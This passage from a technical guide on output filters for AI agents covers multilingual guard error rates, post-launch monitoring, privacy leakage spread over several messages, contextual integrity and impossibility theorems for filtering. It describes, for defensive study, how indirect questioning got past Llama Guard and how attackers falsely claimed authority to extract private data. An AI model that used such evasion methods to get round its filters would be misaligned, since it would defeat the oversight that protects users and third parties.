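| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

False positive rates alone can be misleading. Qwen3Guard's rate is lowest in Hindi, but it flags little Hindi text of any kind and misses more than three quarters of the hate. PolyGuard does poorly on both measures in Arabic, with the highest false positive rate of the eleven languages and the second-highest share of missed hate.

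Using a larger model didn't fix the guards' weakness in Arabic and Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a guard gives a hateful statement a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised this rate from 0.65 to 0.81 on average across nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and the rate in Hindi stayed at 0.54. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software. The guards were also built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, but the task was the same in every language, so the differences between languages are hard to explain by the task alone.

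Results differ on other tests. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that on a set of toxic prompts, WildGuard's F1 score drops from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic, while the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard drops only from 92.1 to 88.4. So the same family of guards can handle Arabic well on one kind of harm and badly on another. The larger version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) instead flags too much in some languages. It wrongly flags 60.7% of harmless text in Indic languages and 52.6% in Southeast Asian ones.

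English isn't always the safest language either. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of chat models, and 22 were more likely to give unsafe answers in English than in languages with little training data. They tested the models' own refusals rather than separate filters, but the result is a good reason to test a filter in each language instead of assuming which will do worst.

Evidence on dialects is older or less direct. Sabadin and colleagues cite 2019 research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also cites disproportionate flagging of text that resembles this dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than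 on White Mainstream English. An output filter mostly reads the agent's prose, so dialect matters most when the agent adopts the user's style, or when an exchange classifier also reads what the user wrote.

Comparing a filter's error rates across languages takes a lot of data, because chance alone can produce large gaps. Suppose a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the builder tests 100 messages in each. The highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about 9 points on average. With 400 messages per language, the difference will still be nearly 5 points. To check whether a gap is real, the builder can shuffle the results among the languages many times and see how often the shuffled data give a gap at least as large.

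Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 messages per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher, and that detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These counts apply separately to harmful and harmless messages. Native speakers should write or check the messages, because machine translations don't show how people write. Testing the filter on a buying agent with suppliers in three countries, each using a different language, would take at least 1,200 messages, so it may make sense to start with the language used for the most business and have a person review messages in the others.

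### What to monitor after launch

The flag rate is the easiest figure to watch. A filter that flags 0.05% of a million messages a month should flag about 500, and chance alone will rarely move this by more than about 45. A month with 600 flags is therefore worth investigating. The cause could be a new version of the agent's model, a new kind of customer or an attack. The builder should also track the rate separately for each language, type of recipient and rule in the policy, because a sharp rise in one small group can barely change the total.

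A steady flag rate doesn't prove that the filter is accurate, so people need to keep labelling samples of both blocked and passed messages. Random samples of passed messages are nearly useless for finding rare misses. In the example with 100 harmful messages in a million, the filter misses 10, and a random sample of 5,000 passed messages would include any of them only about 5% of the time. If eight of the ten score just below the threshold, reviewing the 5,000 highest-scoring passed messages would find all eight. The other two score low because the filter doesn't detect that kind of harm at all. Complaints, red teaming and a second filter of a different kind are better ways to find those.

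User behavior can point to a filter's errors. Users who appeal, rephrase the same question several times or abandon a conversation after a block may have hit a false positive. A user who repeatedly triggers the filter may be trying to get around it. Sharma and colleagues suggest investigating such users and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness.

The builder should rerun the labelled tests whenever the agent's model, the filter, the policy or the surrounding software changes. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end. The builder should also hold back part of the labelled set until a major release, because repeatedly adjusting the filter on the same examples eventually overfits it to them.

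A new version of a filter can run in shadow mode beside the old one. To find out which version is better, people need to label only the messages on which the two disagree. This comparison can't reveal harm that both miss. Sidik and Rokach plan to use shadow mode to collect new test cases from live sessions.

Red teaming has to continue too, because attackers keep developing new methods. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company moved participants directly from one bug bounty to another, which covered the classifiers guarding its new model, Claude Opus 4. It also kept accepting reports of universal bypasses. A smaller company can at least give users an address for reporting harmful messages and mistaken blocks, and name someone who reads the reports and can change the filter.

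## What no filter of single messages can catch

Better engineering reduces many of a filter's errors. A filter that misses harmful replies in Hindi needs better Hindi examples, and one that reacts to the question instead of the reply needs paired training data. Other errors remain however good the classifier becomes. If the same message is harmful in one situation and harmless in another, a filter that reads only the message must classify it the same way both times, so it gets one of them wrong. This happens when the harm depends on other messages, on who reads the text, or on what the reader wants it for. A filter can also miss harm when the text contains evidence of it but finding that evidence takes more computation than the filter can use.

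### Harm spread over several messages

Suppose an HIV clinic in a town of 20,000 people uses an agent to answer questions from the public. The agent never names a patient, but in three true remarks over a few weeks, it reveals that the clinic's first patient works at the secondary school, is over sixty, and moved to the town from Portugal. The school has 80 staff, and the town has 4,000 residents over sixty and 100 from Portugal. If these facts are unrelated, there is only about an 8% chance that anyone else in town fits all three. Someone who collects the remarks can probably name the patient, although each remark alone leaves at least 80 candidates.

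The information that completes a disclosure can also come from someone else. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story in which a priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted a murder. A party guest then greets the priest and says he was that person. Together, the two remarks reveal that the guest confessed to murder, but a complete record of the priest's remarks would not contain that disclosure.

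Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure of what a series of answers reveals. It compares the probability that the asker gives to the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange:

leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) / *p*(before)).

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying it by the final probability gives about 0.02 for the first rise and 1.98 for the second, using natural logarithms.

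For the clinic, assume that the asker starts by considering every resident equally likely, and that only one person fits all three remarks.

| What the asker learns | Residents who fit | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the school | 80 | 0.07 |
| Is over sixty | 4,000 | 0.0004 |
| Moved from Portugal | 100 | 0.05 |
| All three | 1 | 9.9 |

The three remarks together leak about 80 times as much as the sum of their separate scores. A filter that allowed each message to leak up to 0.1 would pass them all.

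Glukhov and colleagues tested a model with Llama Guard 3 screening both the questions and the answers. They used biology and chemistry questions that the guard flags when someone asks them outright. Indirect questioning still made an automated asker more confident of the right answers, and the guard flagged fewer than 6% of the exchanges.

To limit this, a provider could cap the expected leakage from any one exchange at *ε*. Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* exchanges then leak at most *kε*, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. The cap must hold for every asker the provider wants to guard against, including those who already know something. For example, someone who knows the patient's job and age has about 16 candidates left, and the remark about Portugal alone leaks 2.8 to that person.

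Their simplest way of keeping to the cap is to withhold answers at random. The system gives the real answer with probability

*t* = *ε* / (largest expected leakage from one exchange),

or always, if this is above 1, and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. Suppose the clinic wants 20 exchanges to leak no more than 1 in total, and the answers don't depend on one another. Then *ε* is 0.05, and if the worst exchange could leak 2.8, the agent may answer fewer than 2% of questions. Honest callers lose usefulness in the same proportion. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general trade-off for any method that respects the cap. Roughly, honest users can learn a lot only where what they want to know differs from what the provider is protecting.

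A fixed rule can do better than random silence when the facts have a known form. The clinic's software could list what the agent has already disclosed about each patient and block any remark that would narrow the possible matches to fewer than, say, 50 residents. An outcome-based filter could use the same list to predict what the recipient might work out. Classifiers benefit from reading the whole exchange, and some track how it develops. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) describes a probe that measures how the model's activations drift from one turn to the next, so that it can detect gradual steering towards a disclosure. But a classifier that reads only one conversation still misses remarks the agent made in another.

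Teams of agents have the same problem when each agent holds part of the secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) compares two defences. When each agent reasoned about what an asker might infer, the team leaked less but was also noticeably less useful for innocent requests. Letting the agents consult one another before answering gave a better balance between secrecy and usefulness.

The clinic could control the data instead of the wording. In information-flow control, each piece of data carries a label that stays attached as the agent combines or rewrites the data, and a policy stops labelled data from reaching the wrong destination. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) find that only this mechanism covers both leakage through combination and inference across sessions. It would stop all three remarks because they come from a patient's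 file, but it would also stop harmless remarks from the same file.

Keeping records across conversations helps only if the clinic can tell that the same person is asking. It can't always do so, because one person can use several accounts and a group can split up the questions and share the answers. The record is also another sensitive file to protect. An agent that answers the public's questions about opening hours doesn't need the patient files, so the safest arrangement is not to give it access to them.

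### The same sentence to a different reader

A laboratory can properly send the message "The test was positive" to the patient's doctor, but sending it to the patient's employer would be a breach of privacy. Nissenbaum (2004) introduced a theory of such cases in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. The theory holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as medicine, education or friendship.

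A full description of a flow of information has five parts: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it passes. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law". Changing any one part can turn a proper flow into a breach. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many patients would accept a doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but not selling them to a marketing company.

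On this view, privacy differs from secrecy. Citizens expect their own votes to stay secret and their representatives' votes to be public, and neither expectation conflicts with privacy. The norms can also be wrong. Nissenbaum would judge them by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality protects patients from embarrassment, but it also serves medicine, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same purpose can justify reporting an infectious disease to health officials against a patient's wishes. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, but acknowledges the objection that some may persist only because they suit powerful people.

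Builders of privacy filters usually simplify the theory. Das and Fioretto reduce it to a rule with two inputs, the type of information and the recipient's role, which returns 1 if the disclosure is appropriate and 0 if it is not. An insurance agent may receive the details of a policy but not the information meant for the treating doctor. The rule is easy to check, but it returns the same value whether or not the patient has consented, unless the builder adds consent as a third input.

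Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, tested how well a guard model can apply such norms to outgoing messages. In each simulated scenario, one agent holds information about a person, and another agent asks for it. In one, an assistant's agent knows Emily's meeting time and ID number. Her subordinate asks for both but is entitled only to the time.

Without special training, the guard added little. Agents withheld 35.5% of the private items with no defence and 47.0% with the guard. In its written reasoning, the guard often inferred that the agent could pass on private data because the data had reached the agent unblocked. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) warns against this inference. An agent may need a postal address to arrange a delivery, but that doesn't entitle it to include the address in a request for product support.

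Wen and colleagues then improved three defences using recorded failures and tested them on 100 new scenarios:

| Defence | Private items withheld | Shareable items passed on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% |
| Guard that blocks messages | 83.6% | 69.0% |
| Improved standing instructions | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| Guidance before each action | 94.2% | 80.6% |

The trained guard protected far more, but it made the agent less helpful. When a message mixed private and shareable items, the guard blocked the whole message without explaining which part was wrong, and the agent sometimes kept trying until it gave up. The guidance came from a small separate model that read each incoming message and told the agent what it could share with the sender. This worked better because the agent got the guidance before it wrote anything. A builder could still filter the agent's output to catch its mistakes.

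Even people who know the setting may disagree about whether a disclosure violates privacy. According to *Say Something Else* (2026), people's views on this vary with their experiences and preferences, so fixed filtering rules can settle only clear cases, such as whether the client's deadline may go to a supplier. A classifier given the recipient's role can also cover hints, and a forecast can estimate what that particular recipient would do with the information. None of these methods controls what happens when the recipient forwards the message.

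All three also depend on knowing who the recipient is. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, some attackers falsely claimed authority or consent, and the agents usually failed to verify these claims. The software should therefore take the recipient's role from a login or a company directory, not from the conversation.

Limiting what the agent knows avoids some of these judgements. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, in which one model selects the user's data that a task requires and passes only that data to a second model, which talks to outsiders. The second model can't reveal facts it never received, although the first can still select the wrong data. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) applies contextual integrity when the agent retrieves documents, before it writes.

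### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that no filter can work in general, but each of their theorems depends on assumptions that many ordinary uses don't meet.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with filters that must judge what a program will do when run. It relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless.

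The theorem assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, though they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem also assumes that the filter must judge every program correctly. A filter can instead block every program it can't verify, which keeps out the harmful ones but also some harmless ones.

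Another of their theorems covers ordinary text of limited length. It assumes that the model can express its answer in any form the user requests, that the user can recover the original meaning, and that the filter doesn't know which form the user requested. It also assumes that the policy forbids a disguised version of anything it forbids in plain words. Any message could then stand for any other, so a consistent filter would have to allow everything or block everything.

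This doesn't show that filters fail when an agent writes ordinary text to people who read it as written. Glukhov and colleagues also note that real models may not follow such instructions reliably. They suggest that a provider who needs a guarantee could restrict the model to a set of approved outputs, though this makes the model much less useful. The loss is small for some tasks, such as filling in the buying agent's fixed order form.

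In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Most filters are, because few companies would pay to run a second model of equal size on every message. Their main theorem, which concerns filters on users' prompts, assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that harmless prompts are varied, and that "time-lock puzzles" exist. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. Under these assumptions, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no such filter can tell from harmless ones.

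Another theorem applies to output filters. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) states its assumptions most clearly. The theorem assumes that an output's harm depends on its long-term effects, that neither the model nor the filter can look up whether an output is harmful, and that working this out may take far more computation than either has. It again requires time-lock puzzles. Under these assumptions, for every model there is another of similar speed whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter uses more computation than the model.

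Both theorems prove that a bad case exists, but not that the model a company uses is such a case, or how often its filter will fail. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, and they point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A purchasing manager, for example, can see at once that an e-mail reveals a deadline. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics.

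The theorems refute the claim that an external filter using little compute can make any model safe. This matters most when a company doesn't trust the model or its developer. Ball and colleagues also conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and that auditors should therefore have it. The theorems support this only in part, because they don't prove that a filter with such access would succeed. The evidence for linear probes, which do use the model's internals, comes from tests.

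Ball and colleagues also use their results to argue against a proposal by Bengio and others to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Bengio and others accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the agent. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that a company may need both a system that predicts and one that acts, although it would have to pay for both.

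Rules, classifiers and forecasts still help against ordinary mistakes, and a builder can measure how many they catch. For the cases they can't classify, Glukhov and colleagues recommend methods from computer security, such as access controls and monitoring of users. These methods don't depend on interpreting the text correctly. If the buying agent's account can't spend more than $10,000 a day, that limit holds even when the filter misclassifies every e-mail.

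### The same text for a different purpose

An explanation of how fraudsters win the trust of elderly people helps both a bank that wants to warn its customers and a fraudster. If both ask the same question and receive the same answer, a filter that reads only the text has to treat both cases alike. On that text, the filter's recall equals its false positive rate, and its precision can't exceed the share of askers who mean harm.

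The builder can still compare costs, using the break-even share *L* / (*H* + *L*) from the discussion of doubtful cases. Suppose one asker in 1,000 is a fraudster, helping a fraudster does $20,000 of harm on average (*H*), and refusing an honest person costs $5 (*L*). The break-even share is 0.025% and the actual share is 0.1%, so it is cheaper to refuse everyone, even though 999 of every 1,000 of them are honest. If the service can confirm that an asker works in a bank's fraud department, the share of fraudsters among such askers might be one in 100,000, or 0.001%, and sending them the same text becomes the better choice.

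Filters can narrow the conflict by checking what the answer contains. A classifier can pass a description of warning signs and block a script that someone could read out over the phone. An outcome-based filter can also take into account what the asker could easily find elsewhere. Blocking an explanation that the bank's leaflet already gives prevents almost no fraud. The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues accounts for this by starting from what the asker already knows.

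A stated purpose is weaker evidence, since anyone can write "I work for a bank". In one example from Wen and colleagues, two untrained safeguard models identified a credit score and a home address as sensitive, but let the agent share both because they accepted the asker's stated reason for needing them.

Contextual integrity has a similar gap, because its five parts describe how information reaches a recipient but not what the recipient does with it. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding use as a sixth part, since American privacy rules for health and finance often refer to it, and she is increasingly persuaded. Even then, a filter could check only the use that the recipient promises, and enforcing that promise would take a contract, an audit or a law.

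Decisions in dual-use cases therefore depend mostly on checking who is asking. Verified researchers, for example, get access to biology that Fable 5 otherwise withholds. A verified person may still misuse an answer or lose control of an account, and a student or independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. Records across conversations can add evidence of purpose, for example if someone who asked how fraudsters gain trust later asks for a list of people who live alone. But a provider that keeps such records also learns what its honest users worry about, so it needs rules on who may read them and when to delete them.
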